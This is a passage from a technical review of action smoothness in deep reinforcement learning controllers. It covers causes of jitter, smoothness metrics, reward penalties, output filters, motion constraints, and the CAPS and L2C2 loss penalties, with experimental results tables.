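# Action smoothness in learned continuous controllers and its effect on robustness to altered observations

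## Why learned controllers jitter and how smoothness is measured

Action smoothness is how gradually a controller changes its commands over time. It matters most for controllers trained with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, usually in simulation, to control a robot, drone or vehicle. These networks often perform well on the training task but send the motors commands that swing back and forth many times a second. This jitter, also called chatter or action oscillation, wastes energy, heats motors, wears out gears, and can make a controller that works in simulation fail on hardware.

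Since about 2020, researchers have proposed many remedies for jitter, from extra terms in the training objective to networks that cannot react strongly to small changes in their input. Such networks might also be harder to mislead by tampering with their sensors, depending on which kind of smoothness the method provides.

### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the machine's state, such as joint angles and speeds. The policy, here a neural network, maps the observed state s to an action a, such as a set of motor torques. Actuators carry out the action, which moves the machine to a new state, and the loop repeats. According to *ACERAC* (2021), a paper on learning with very short time steps, common simulated benchmarks run this loop at 20 to 60 Hz, while real robots typically need 200 to 500 Hz.

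During training, the simulator also returns a reward after each step, a number that is high when the machine does what the designer wants. The return is the sum of all rewards in a run, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

Most current algorithms train two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates how much return will follow from a given state, or from a given action in a given state; the latter estimate has the symbol Q(s, a). Five algorithms recur in the work on smoothness:

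- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) trains an actor with one fixed action per state and adjusts it in the direction in which the critic's estimate Q rises.
- TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) does the same with two critics and relies on the lower estimate, which curbs over-optimism.
- SAC (soft actor-critic) trains an actor that draws its actions at random from a learned distribution, and adds a bonus for keeping that distribution broad.
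- TRPO (trust region policy optimisation) makes actions more likely when they turned out better than the policy's average, and limits how far one update may move the policy.
- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) follows the same idea as TRPO with a cheaper limit on the size of the update.

None of the five contains anything that favours smooth commands, unless the designer puts it into the reward.

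### A tracking problem with a known answer

Learned controllers can jitter even when the physics is simple. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) includes a test in which the policy controls a single number. A point at position c should reach a goal g. The policy observes the error s = g − c, and its action a is added to the position, so the next position is c + a. There is no inertia, delay or noise. The best action is a = s, which takes the point to the goal in one step.

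Instead, the trained TD3 policy was close to an on-off rule, pushing hard one way when the error was positive and hard the other way when it was negative. The other algorithms behaved similarly. Such a rule makes the actions oscillate. For example, suppose actions can range from −1 to 1 and the goal lies 0.3 ahead. The ideal policy outputs 0.3 and then zero. An on-off policy outputs 1 and overshoots, which leaves an error of −0.7. It then outputs −1, which returns the error to 0.3, so the command keeps flipping between 1 and −1 at every step.

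This policy is inaccurate as well as rough. Its average error is 0.5, while the ideal policy has none, so the agents were not trading smoothness for accuracy. Mysore and colleagues suggest that oscillation learned early in training acts as a local minimum that the agents fail to escape. Adding CAPS, a penalty on differences between actions, brought a network of the same architecture close to the ideal straight line, which shows that the network could represent a better policy than ordinary training had found.

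### What causes jitter

One explanation starts from the reward. If large actions cost nothing, theory often recommends the largest ones available. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, set this out for systems in which the action enters the equations of motion linearly and must stay between −1 and 1. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result of optimal control, the best action at each moment maximises β·a − c(a). Here c(a) is the cost of acting, and β expresses how much a unit of action is worth at that moment. The form of the cost then decides the form of the controller:

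- With no cost, the expression is a straight line in a, and its maximum lies at 1 or −1 depending on the sign of β. Control theorists call this bang-bang control.
- With cost |a|, the best action is full forward, full reverse or nothing.
- With cost a², the best action is β/2 until it reaches the limit, so the command varies gradually with β.

Their experiments fit the theory. They replaced the usual continuous policy with one that could choose only the two extremes of the action range, and it performed about as well across most of the simulated tasks. Ordinary continuous policies also moved toward the extremes without being restricted to them, most clearly on the finger, walker and quadruped tasks. On a cart-and-pole task whose reward does penalize actions, the policy swung the pole up with extreme commands and then balanced it with commands near zero.

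A bang-bang controller can issue extreme commands without jittering, because it may switch between them only a few times in a whole manoeuvre. It switches rapidly when β stays close to zero, where a tiny change in the state flips β's sign. This happens when a machine is holding still near its goal.

Jitter also depends on the control rate, which is how often the policy issues commands. Mysore and colleagues noticed that networks seemed more prone to rough behaviour when they could act much faster than the machine could respond. *Tune to Learn* (2026) measured the effect of control rate on policies transferred from simulation to hardware, across many stiffness and damping settings of the robot's joints. A run counted as a jitter failure if the standard deviation of any joint's velocity exceeded 0.04 radians per second over the last two seconds. Such failures fell from 21.8% of runs at 100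 Hz to 5.0% at 10 Hz, with the steepest drop between 50 and 20 Hz. The paper's proposed explanation is that at low rates the joints settle before the next command arrives, and the policy has fewer chances to react to brief disturbances that were absent from training.

High rates also cause problems outside reinforcement learning. *Learning High-Frequency Continuous Action Chunks in Latent Space* (2026) trained three systems to imitate recorded demonstrations, at 60 Hz and at 15 Hz, and the 60 Hz versions were generally less accurate and less smooth.

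Sensor noise is a separate cause of jitter. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LipsNet++*, treat it as one of two fundamental causes, along with a policy function that is not smooth. Noise makes existing jitter worse. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that the roughness of a PPO policy's commands rose by two thirds when they added random errors of up to half the normal spread of each sensor reading. The policy also jittered without noise, as did the agents in the tracking problem.

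### Steep policies

The remaining cause is the shape of the policy function. *LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) defines action fluctuation as large differences between consecutive actions despite only slight changes of state, and attributes it to the actor's high Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz constant of a policy is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. If it is L, two states at distance d receive actions at most L·d apart. A local Lipschitz constant gives the same bound only within a limited region, such as the neighbourhood of one state.

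For small changes, the Jacobian gives the same information. It is the matrix J(s) of derivatives of each action component with respect to each state component. Its spectral norm is the largest change in action per unit change in state, over all directions of state change. In a one-dimensional problem, the Jacobian is the slope of the policy.

Why should training produce steep policies? Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, trace the steepness back to the critic. In DDPG, TD3 and SAC the actor climbs towards the action that the critic rates highest. At that action the derivative of Q with respect to a is zero, provided that the action lies inside the permitted range. Differentiating this condition with respect to the state gives the Jacobian of the critic's preferred action:

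J(s) = −(∂²Q/∂a²)⁻¹ · ∂²Q/∂a∂s

The right-hand factor measures how quickly the direction of improvement changes with the state. The inverse in front of it measures how flat the peak is. When the peak is nearly flat, a slight tilt moves its highest point, the preferred action, a long way. If that rate of change is at most M and the curvature is at least μ, the Lipschitz constant is at most M/μ.

The bound requires the critic to have a proper peak, but Lee and colleagues found that their curvature condition held for ordinary critics in only 14 to 47% of the states the policy visited. Better support comes from changing the critic and measuring the effect on the actor. *POISE* (2026) adds a penalty to the critic's training and leaves the actor's objective unchanged. With TD3, this reduced the roughness of the commands by a factor of 5.9 on average over six tasks.

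The critic's peaks cannot fully explain the jitter, because PPO also produces it without following the gradient of Q. Ahn and colleagues used plain PPO to train a policy to hold a robot arm's hand near a target. The policy kept the hand within 10 cm of the target in every simulated trial, but in only 8.3% of trials on the real arm, where the motions oscillated too much to stay near the target.

The task itself can also call for actions that change sharply with small changes in the observation. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (2024) points out that the best policy for swinging up a pendulum is known to be non-smooth. A strict enough limit on a policy's sensitivity may therefore exclude every good policy.

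### Temporal and spatial smoothness

Mysore and colleagues distinguish two properties. A policy has temporal smoothness if consecutive actions along a trajectory differ little. It has spatial smoothness if it gives similar actions for similar states, whether or not one state follows the other. Ahn and colleagues connect the two through the chain rule. Without noise, the action changes at the rate

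da/dt = J(s) · ds/dt

so a calm signal can come from a small Jacobian or from a state that hardly moves. It can also come from a state that moves only in directions to which the policy happens to be insensitive.

A policy's commands can change smoothly even when the policy is very sensitive to sensor error. Suppose a policy with one input follows the rule a = 50·s, and the machine is close to rest, with its state drifting by 0.0001 per step. The commands change by 0.005 per step, which would look flat on a plot, but a sensor error of 0.01 shifts the command by 0.5 even if the machine stays where it is. If the rule is instead a = s and the machine's state swings by 0.2 per step, the commands change forty times as much from step to step, but the same sensor error shifts them by only 0.01, one-fiftieth as much.

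The sensor error in this example is an observation perturbation, a bounded change to what the policy observes while the true state stays the same. It may be random or chosen by an adversary. Temporal smoothness alone does not limit how much the action changes in response, because the perturbed reading may not resemble any state the machine usually passes through. Low sensitivity, however, does produce temporal smoothness whenever the observed state changes slowly, because a policy with Lipschitz constant L changes its action by at most L times the change in its observation.

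### Measuring the signal

Most published smoothness figures describe the commands a policy sends during a test run. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (Christmann, Luo and colleagues, 2024) measures observable oscillation and explicitly sets aside the smoothness of the policy's mapping from observations to actions.

The simplest measure of smoothness is the action rate. In *Athena-WBC*, a study of humanoid robots, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compute it as the average squared difference between consecutive actions. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) uses the average absolute difference instead. Both depend on the control rate, because dividing the same movement into more steps makes the differences between consecutive actions smaller.

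Other measures describe the machine's motion, such as joint acceleration, the rate at which a joint's velocity changes, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A heavy limb evens out rapid changes in commands, so it may move smoothly even when the motor driving it does not.

The most common measure in this literature works with frequencies. Mysore and colleagues decompose the command signal into oscillations by a Fourier transform and define the smoothness score

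Sm = 2/(n·fₛ) · Σ Mᵢ·fᵢ

where fₛ is the sampling frequency, n the number of frequency bins, and Mᵢ the amplitude of the oscillation at frequency fᵢ. Lower is smoother. Take one second of commands at 100 Hz, which gives 50 bins from 1 to 50 Hz. The factor in front is 2/(50·100) = 0.0004. An oscillation of amplitude 1 at 2 Hz scores 0.0004·2 = 0.0008, and one at 40 Hz scores 0.016.

*POISE* uses a variant that leaves the Fourier transform unnormalised. For these signals it gives values 25 times as high:

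| Signal (one second at 100 Hz) | Sm, formula of Mysore and colleagues | Sm, formula of *POISE* | Action rate, formula of Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amplitude 1 at 2 Hz | 0.0008 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Amplitude 1 at 40 Hz | 0.016 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Amplitude 20 at 2 Hz | 0.016 | 0.4 | 3.2 |

The last two rows have the same Sm, although one is a fast tremor and the other a large, slow swing. Mysore and colleagues call the score a mean frequency, but the formula does not divide by the total amplitude, so larger commands raise the score even when their frequencies stay the same. Jiang and colleagues separate frequency from amplitude by reporting the share of the signal's power between 8 and 25 Hz. In their humanoid, this share rose from 0.9% to 6.3% when they removed the smoothness terms from the reward. They also saw the opposite problem, a slow body sway that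 changes the action very little per step. Penalties on action differences did not remove the sway at any weight they tried.

A smoothness score means little without the return beside it, because a constant signal scores perfectly whatever the task needs. In the benchmark by Christmann and colleagues, a simulated hand had to turn a cube to a given orientation. A network with restricted weights in its output layer reached an Sm of 0.09, against 1.82 for the unrestricted network (lower is smoother). But it had stopped doing the task, and its return was 166, against 5,025 for the unrestricted network.

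Smoothness scores also can't be compared across tasks, as Mysore and colleagues warn. Reacher, a two-jointed arm, and Ant, a four-legged walker, need different movements and have different actuators. Even scores for the same task may not be comparable between papers. For plain PPO on the pendulum benchmark, Mysore and colleagues report about 0.009, Ahn and colleagues 0.47, and Christmann and colleagues 0.77. Differences in training may explain some of this roughly eightyfold gap, but the more likely cause is how each group scaled the Fourier transform.

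Sm depends on the control frequency unless the signal speeds up along with the sampling, although Christmann and colleagues describe it as independent. For a fixed 2 Hz oscillation recorded for one second, the original formula gives 0.0008 at 100 Hz and 0.0002 at 200 Hz. Sm values are therefore safe to compare only between methods within one study, on the same task and with the same set-up.

### Measuring the policy

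The steep policy a = 50·s would score well on all of these measures while its machine sits still. Measuring spatial smoothness requires testing the function itself. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard and in practice infeasible for large networks, so researchers estimate the constant. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* uses gradient ascent to search for inputs that maximize the ratio of output change to input change. The result is a lower bound on the constant, since the search may miss the steepest point.

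Ahn and colleagues instead perturb each observation the policy receives during a run with ten samples of random noise and average the squared change in its action. This takes little compute and stays close to real operating conditions, but it underestimates how much a deliberately chosen perturbation can change the action. For a policy with 100 inputs and one output, a small perturbation in a random direction typically changes the action about a tenth as much as one of the same size in the worst direction.

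## Smoothness through reward terms, output filters and motion limits

The simplest remedies for jitter leave the policy's network and training loss unchanged. A designer can lower the reward when commands change abruptly, filter the commands before they reach the motors, or set limits on the motion and reduce the return of runs that exceed them. These methods act on the commands a policy sends as the machine moves, so they promote temporal smoothness but do not directly limit how strongly the policy reacts to an altered observation.

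### Action-rate rewards

The most common reward term is the action-rate penalty. It subtracts an amount that grows with the change since the previous action:

rₜ = r_task − β · Σ |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|

Here r_task is the task reward, the sum is over all action components, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Some designs square the differences, and some also penalise the second difference, aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂, which is zero when a command changes at a constant rate and large when it reverses.

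A heavy vehicle responds almost identically to a steady command and to a rapidly alternating one with the same average. Shamass (2026) argues in *ZAPS-DA* that, without a penalty on action changes, the critic therefore assigns the two about the same value, and nothing in training steers the policy away from jitter. Penalizing each change makes the values differ. Because the penalty depends on the previous action, the networks must receive that action as an input. Seyde and colleagues add it to the state when they use such a penalty.

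The form of the penalty affects which action changes the policy learns to make. *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the linear penalty above with a logarithmic one, β · Σ ln(1 + |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|). Every five minutes, its controller sets each of seven fans in a simulated office to a speed from 0 to 3. The logarithm grows more slowly than the change, so it penalizes occasional large adjustments less heavily. This keeps the penalty from dominating the reward early in training, when the actions are random.

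The logarithm also penalizes one jump less than several small steps. Before weighting, the penalty for raising a fan from 0 to 3 at once is ln 4, or about 1.4, while the total for three single steps is 3 · ln 2, or about 2.1. The linear penalty is 3 either way. A squared penalty is 9 for the jump and 3 for the single steps, so it favours gradual changes.

In the simulated office, the linear penalty gave smoother control than the logarithmic one. Yang and colleagues measured fluctuation as the sum of squared speed changes over the seven fans. It was 6.86 for their controller without a penalty, 4.01 with the logarithmic penalty and 2.13 with the linear one, while energy use and comfort barely changed. Other controllers performed worse when made smoother. With DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm that learns a model of its environment, the linear penalty halved the fluctuation but raised energy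 use from 149 to 155 kWh and the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants from 9.9% to 12.8%.

### Choosing the weight

A policy that does nothing incurs no action-rate penalty, whereas early attempts at the task incur the penalty and gain little reward. If β is large, the policy can therefore learn to do nothing before it discovers movements that would gain more reward. If β is small, even a slight gain from a rapid correction outweighs the penalty, and the jitter remains. Christmann and colleagues cite both failures as reasons to look for smoothing methods that don't change the reward.

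Experiments with a related penalty, on the size of actions, show how inaction arises. Seyde and colleagues trained policies on simulated tasks with sparse rewards, which a policy earns only after it has achieved something. Ordinary continuous policies solved the cart-and-pole and walking tasks without the penalty, but when it was added they minimised the penalty and ended with a return of zero. Policies restricted to the two extreme actions still solved the tasks, because they could not reduce the penalty by taking smaller actions.

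Penalties can also make a policy delay moving. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a robot that received its main reward for being at a target at the end of an episode, and penalties throughout that were larger while it walked. Because training discounts later rewards and penalties, walking later reduced the total discounted penalty. The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run. Adding a small penalty for waiting far from the target corrected this.

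Even a well-chosen penalty weight may improve robustness only a little. Seyde and colleagues added penalties on action size and on action differences to simulated walker and quadruped tasks, then tested the policies with noisy, delayed, missing and frozen sensor signals. The actions became smaller and smoother, but the gaits withstood the disturbances only slightly better. On the quadruped, performance on the original task also fell.

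### Moving the penalty out of the reward

Fast movements need fast changes in commands, so an action-rate penalty can hinder a policy that has to jump or kick. Jiang and colleagues studied this conflict in July 2026 on a simulated 80 kg humanoid imitating recorded human motions. Their baseline had smoothness and effort penalties in the reward. They compared it with a version that had neither, and with versions that replaced them with a smoothness penalty in the policy's training loss, either CAPS or Grad-CAPS. Grad-CAPS penalises changes in the action's rate of change.

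| Smoothing | Action power at 8–25 Hz | Action rate | Success, ordinary motions | Success, hard motions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalties | 0.9% | 0.54 | 98.18% | 91.81% |
| None | 6.3% | 1.46 | 99.46% | 95.33% |
| CAPS loss | 1.1% | 0.85 | 98.75% | 93.30% |
| Grad-CAPS loss | 0.7% | 0.56 | 98.95% | 93.39% |

The reward penalties suppressed the jitter but lowered success on the hard motions by 3.5 percentage points. Grad-CAPS recovered 1.6 of those points with commands about as smooth as the baseline's. Jiang and colleagues removed the action-rate penalty together with the penalties on torque, joint speed and joint acceleration, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the action-rate penalty. Some of the gain may come from letting the robot use more force.

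Jiang and colleagues combined several specialised policies into one network and trained it further without smoothness rewards. The final controller was rougher than the baseline, with an action rate of 1.03, almost twice as high. Its success rate on the hard motions was 94.89%. They had not yet published quantitative results from a real robot.

### Output filters

A low-pass filter passes slow changes in a command and weakens fast ones. A simple example is the exponential moving average:

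uₜ = α · aₜ + (1 − α) · uₜ₋₁

where a is the policy's command and u is what the motor receives. With α = 0.2, a command that flips between 1 and −1 at every step reaches the motor as a ripple of about 0.11. The price is delay. If the command jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, the motor's input takes ten steps to reach 0.89.

The filter acts in the same way on the effects of a false sensor reading. If the reading shifts the policy's command for a single step, the motor at first receives only a fifth of the shift, but if the reading stays false, the whole shift eventually gets through. A filter can therefore reduce the effect of brief disturbances, but not that of an adversary who keeps pushing the observations in one direction.

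A filter also has memory, so the command the motor receives depends on uₜ₋₁, which the policy does not normally observe. The same observation and command can therefore lead to different next states. This breaks the Markov assumption of reinforcement learning, that the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. Adding uₜ₋₁ to the observation solves the problem for the exponential average. For a filter that averages the last ten commands, the observation must include the previous nine, and the longer input makes the policy harder to learn.

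Mysore and colleagues tested the effect of adding a filter to a policy trained without one. They used the tracking problem in which a point should reach a goal, and tuned the filters on a conventional controller. A median filter and an exponential moving average caused slight overshoot and oscillation. A finite-impulse-response filter, which takes a weighted average of a fixed number of recent commands, caused a complete loss of control. They attribute these failures to the network overfitting to the dynamics it trained on and overcompensating when the response changes.

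Delay alone can have the same effect, even on the ideal policy a = s. With an exponential average and α = 0.2, the point covers a fifth of the distance in the first step instead of all of it, so the policy keeps commanding movement while the filter is still applying earlier commands. The point overshoots by almost half the original distance. With a plain average of the last ten commands, it overshoots by the full distance, then by 1.6 times that distance on the other side, and the swings keep growing until the commands reach their limits.

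Training with the filter in place should let the policy adapt to the delay. But in preliminary tests by Mysore and colleagues, policies could fail to learn at all unless they also observed the history. With the history included, training succeeded on some simple tasks but not on their drone, a failure they attribute to the drone's more complex dynamics.

Christmann and colleagues agree that memory is a major drawback, but call filtering effective and common in practice, especially in robotics. The failures on the tracking problem therefore count against adding a filter as an afterthought, not against filters in general. Christmann and colleagues also point out that filtering can make the policy's raw commands oscillate even more. A policy trained with a filter can exaggerate its commands so that they still have an effect after filtering, so a smooth signal at the motor is weak evidence that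 the policy itself is smooth.

### Learning from a filter that sees the future

The delay grows with the amount of smoothing. Shamass measured this trade-off in a driving simulator where the policy issued ten commands per second. To match the steering smoothness of his own method, a moving average had to delay commands by about 0.84 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 23 metres in that time.

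A filter can avoid the delay if it uses future commands as well as past ones. The Savitzky–Golay filter, for example, fits a parabola to a window of commands and takes the parabola's value at the centre. This works on recordings but not while driving, when half the commands in the window have not been issued yet. ZAPS-DA, the method Shamass proposes, trains an ordinary policy and filters its recorded actions in this way. A second network learns to predict the smoothed action from the current observation, and only this network drives the car.

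Over three training runs, the second network reduced steering jitter by a factor of 14.7, compared with 3.2 for the best version of CAPS that Shamass could tune. It earned almost the same reward as the unsmoothed policy. However, it crashed in 14% of test drives instead of 9%, probably because the filter had smoothed away some of the sharp braking that avoids collisions. When Shamass widened the filter window for the throttle and brake from 7 to 17 commands, the network crashed in 39% of drives. All of these tests took place in simulation, without sensor delay or actuator noise.

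*LipsNet++* takes another route and makes the filter a trainable part of the policy network.

### Limits on the motion

Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (September 2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, object that the weight of a smoothness reward has no physical meaning. A designer cannot tell from β how fast a joint may accelerate, and a weight that works on flat ground may be too weak on rough terrain. Their method, DeCap, uses constrained reinforcement learning, in which the policy maximises its return while keeping certain quantities below fixed limits. Its reward contains no smoothness terms.

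DeCap sets separate limits for a humanoid's upper and lower body, because the legs must react quickly to uneven ground while the arms should stay steady, for example to carry a load.

| Quantity | Limit for arms | Limit for legs and waist |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate (rad/s) | 5 | 20 |
| Joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 20 | 600 |
| Joint torque (Nm) | 4 | 20 |
| Joint velocity (rad/s) | 1.5 | 10 |

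Panchal and colleagues derived these numbers from the motion of an existing controller. They set the leg limits near its normal operating range and the arm limits near the lower end of what they observed, because they judged larger arm movements during walking to be mostly oscillation.

At each step, training divides every measured quantity by its limit. The resulting ratio x determines a termination probability δ, the probability that the run ends at that step:

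- Below x = 0.7, δ is zero.
- Between 0.7 and 1, δ = p · (1 − (1 − u)²), where u = (x − 0.7)/0.3 rises from 0 to 1 across this margin. The constant p is 0.5 for the arms and 0.25 for the legs and waist.
- From x = 1 upwards, δ starts at p and rises towards 1 with the size of the violation, relative to a running average of the largest violations.

In the middle range, DeCap uses a bounded barrier, a penalty that increases before the policy reaches the limit but never exceeds p. Classical barrier methods use a penalty such as −ln(1 − u), which also increases before the limit but grows to infinity there and makes training unstable.

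The barrier changes the policy's return during training by multiplying all later rewards by 1 − δ, using the largest δ over all constraints. Suppose an arm's action rate reaches 4.25 rad/s, which is 85% of its limit. Then u is 0.5 and δ is 0.375, so all later rewards shrink by 37.5%. This discourages the policy from approaching the limit only if expected future rewards are positive, because ending early would raise the return if they were negative.

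In simulation, Panchal and colleagues compared DeCap with several alternatives on flat ground:

| Method | Action rate, arms | Action rate, legs and waist |
|---|---|---|
| Action-rate reward | 4.57 | 11.99 |
| Reward on first and second differences | 1.72 | 5.92 |
| LCP (penalty on the policy's gradient) | 1.76 | 8.75 |
| CaT (termination, same limits for the whole body) | 1.63 | 6.70 |
| DeCap without the barrier | 0.83 | 5.99 |
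| DeCap | 0.65 | 5.02 |

Most of the improvement in the arms comes from the separate limits. CaT, an earlier method based on termination, applied the loose leg limits to the whole body, and its arm figure was about twice that of DeCap without the barrier. Adding the barrier reduced DeCap's figure further, from 0.83 to 0.65. None of the rival methods treated the arms more strictly than the legs, so the comparison does not test how well a reward with a heavier penalty on the arms would have done.

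The smoother motion reduced walking performance only slightly. DeCap's average error in following the commanded speed was 0.30 m/s, against 0.28 m/s for the plain action-rate reward. DeCap does not guarantee that the policy stays within its limits, but the policy exceeded those on acceleration and action rate in fewer than 0.2% of steps, compared with 5 to 8% for the plain reward. The results were sensitive to the barrier's settings. When the barrier began at 50% of the limit instead of 70%, training collapsed and the arms exceeded their limits in about 4% of steps. A steeper barrier reduced violations but raised the speed error to as much as 0.38 m/s.

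Panchal and colleagues then ran the policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid. DeCap's action rate in the arms was 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the reward on first and second differences, and its joint acceleration in the arms was lower by a factor of 2.18. In the legs, the action rates were nearly the same, at 1.03 and 1.04. These are averages over three walks, and the arm figures varied considerably between walks.

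The robot's head, torso and wrist also rotated less with DeCap on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes, although the difference at the head was negligible on slopes. When the robot carried a 1.2 kg weight in its right hand, a load it had never carried in training, it completed every run without help with DeCap, while an operator had to steady it under the baseline. Other robots may need new limits, because the right values depend on the actuators and Panchal and colleagues still choose them by hand.

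## Penalties on action differences between chosen pairs of states

CAPS and Grad-CAPS, the loss penalties that Jiang and colleagues tested on a humanoid, belong to a family of methods that penalise the distance between the actions a policy would take in two chosen states. The methods differ mainly in which states they pair.

De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen explain in *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions* why it matters whether the penalty is part of the reward or of the training loss. A reward penalty affects the policy only through the critic, which must learn from many recorded steps how changes in the action affect the return, and may never learn this accurately. A loss penalty changes the policy's parameters directly, and a single recorded step is enough to start smoothing.

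In experiments with TD3 in a motorway driving simulator, heavier reward penalties made the commands smoother but the driving worse. The loss penalty made the commands even smoother, without reducing performance at the weights tested.

### CAPS

CAPS, short for conditioning for action policy smoothness, adds two penalties to whatever objective J the learning algorithm already maximises. Mysore and colleagues define it as

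J_CAPS = J − λ_T · L_T − λ_S · L_S

L_T = ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖

L_S = ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄)‖, with s̄ drawn from N(sₜ, σ)

Here π(s) is the policy's action in state s, and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. The temporal term L_T compares the actions in two consecutive states. The spatial term L_S compares the action in a state with the action in a random neighbour s̄, drawn from a normal distribution around that state. The weights λ_T and λ_S set how strongly each term counts against the return. The standard deviation σ sets how far the neighbours lie from the state, and Mysore and colleagues choose it to match the expected measurement noise or tolerance.

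With an algorithm such as TD3, one update of the policy runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of recorded steps from memory, each with a state and the state that followed it.
2. Compute the current policy's action in both states.
3. Add random noise of size σ to the first state and compute the policy's action there as well.
4. Average the two distances over the batch, multiply them by their weights, and subtract them from the critic's estimate of the policy's actions.
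5. Adjust the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the result.

The critic's own training stays the same. After training, the policy runs exactly as fast as one trained without CAPS.

The temporal and spatial terms detect different faults. In the earlier example, the steep rule a = 50·s has a temporal term of 0.005, but its spatial term averages about 0.4 with σ = 0.01. For the gentle rule a = s, the temporal term is 0.2 and the spatial term averages about 0.008. Like any test with random noise, the spatial term understates the policy's reaction to the worst neighbouring state.

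Mysore and colleagues tested CAPS on four simulated tasks with four algorithms, training 11 agents for each combination. The table gives the smoothness score Sm in thousandths, without and with CAPS (lower is smoother).

| Algorithm | Pendulum | LunarLander | Reacher | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 47.6 → 7.09 | 34.9 → 16.7 | 4.56 → 3.69 | 2.73 → 1.31 |
| TD3 | 43.9 → 5.92 | 37.9 → 16.7 | 5.70 → 4.63 | 9.09 → 7.89 |
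| SAC | 9.32 → 4.93 | 8.14 → 7.62 | 5.99 → 5.00 | 6.53 → 6.11 |
| PPO | 9.29 → 8.09 | 11.4 → 10.0 | 4.49 → 3.38 | 6.09 → 1.60 |

The smoothness score, where lower is smoother, fell in all 16 cases. TD3's score on the pendulum fell by a factor of 7.4, but its average reward also dropped, from −153 to −173, because the smoother agents took longer to reach the upright position. On Reacher, scores fell by only 17 to 25%. Mysore and colleagues attribute the small gains on Reacher and Ant to the dynamics of those machines, but PPO's score on Ant fell by 74%, so dynamics cannot fully explain the Ant results.

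SAC and PPO were much smoother than DDPG and TD3 on the pendulum and the lander even without CAPS. Mysore and colleagues suspect this is because the randomness in SAC's and PPO's actions lets them explore more widely. On Ant, the average reward rose with CAPS for all four algorithms, but rewards varied so much between agents that the increase may be due to chance.

### Setting the weight

Mysore and colleagues chose their weights separately for each algorithm and task. De Cooman and colleagues explain that one weight does not suit every task because TD3 balances the penalty against the critic's estimate Q, which grows with the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the same weight has only a tenth of the effect. After scaling the rewards to a common range, De Cooman and colleagues could use the same weight on ten benchmark tasks.

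They kept only the temporal term, with squared distances, and varied the first action in the comparison and the weight's schedule. The first action was either the one recorded at the time or the one the current policy would take. The weight either stayed fixed, stayed at zero for the first 60% of training and then rose steadily, or rose whenever the measured roughness exceeded a chosen limit and fell when the policy was smoother than necessary.

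Recomputing the actions and using a penalty weight that starts later in training and then rises gave the best balance between smoothness and return. Compared with plain TD3, it reduced the average squared change between actions by 66 to 99%, and its return stayed within about 3% of TD3's on all ten tasks. Recorded actions with a fixed weight gave similar smoothness, but the return fell by 22% on Ant and 28% on Minitaur, another four-legged robot. A loss penalty that acts from the start, like a heavy reward penalty, can keep the policy from discovering good movements.

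### Neighbours on the scale of the motion

In *L2C2*, Kobayashi (2022) argues that CAPS makes policies too smooth. The temporal term penalizes differences between consecutive actions along the whole trajectory. Only a constant action makes all of these differences zero, so a strong penalty pulls the policy towards ignoring the state. In the spatial term, a suitable σ depends on the units and range of every sensor, and a value that is too large penalizes the policy for responding to differences that matter.

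L2C2, short for locally Lipschitz continuous constraint, merges the two terms and takes the size of the neighbourhood from the motion itself. If the machine moved from s to s′ in one step, the neighbour is

s̃ = s + (s′ − s) · u

where u is a random number for each state component, between −1 and 1 in Kobayashi's experiments. If a joint turned by 0.02 radians during the step and its speed changed by 0.5, the neighbour differs from s by at most 0.02 in the angle and 0.5 in the speed. The penalty also weakens with distance. In the experiments its weight was 1 right beside s, about 0.02 halfway to the edge of the neighbourhood, and 0.01 at the edge. This leaves the policy room to change its action between one state and the next.

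A constant policy still minimises this penalty because the neighbourhoods along a trajectory touch, so L2C2 weakens the pull towards a constant policy without removing it. L2C2 also does not perturb readings that stay the same during a step, such as the position of a fixed target, so it does not limit the policy's sensitivity to sensor errors in those readings.

Kobayashi compared the methods on four simulated tasks with noisy observations, using 18 training runs each. Roughness here is the average distance between consecutive actions.

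| Task | Return, no penalty | Return, CAPS | Return, L2C2 | Roughness, no penalty | Roughness, CAPS | Roughness, L2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 650 | 240 | 694 | 0.084 | 0.026 | 0.075 |
| Reacher | 14.7 | −1.6 | 15.4 | 0.132 | 0.003 | 0.096 |
| Hopper | 1,562 | 762 | 2,092 | 0.157 | 0.004 | 0.174 |
| Ant | 2,724 | 911 | 2,763 | 0.635 | 0.002 | 0.531 |

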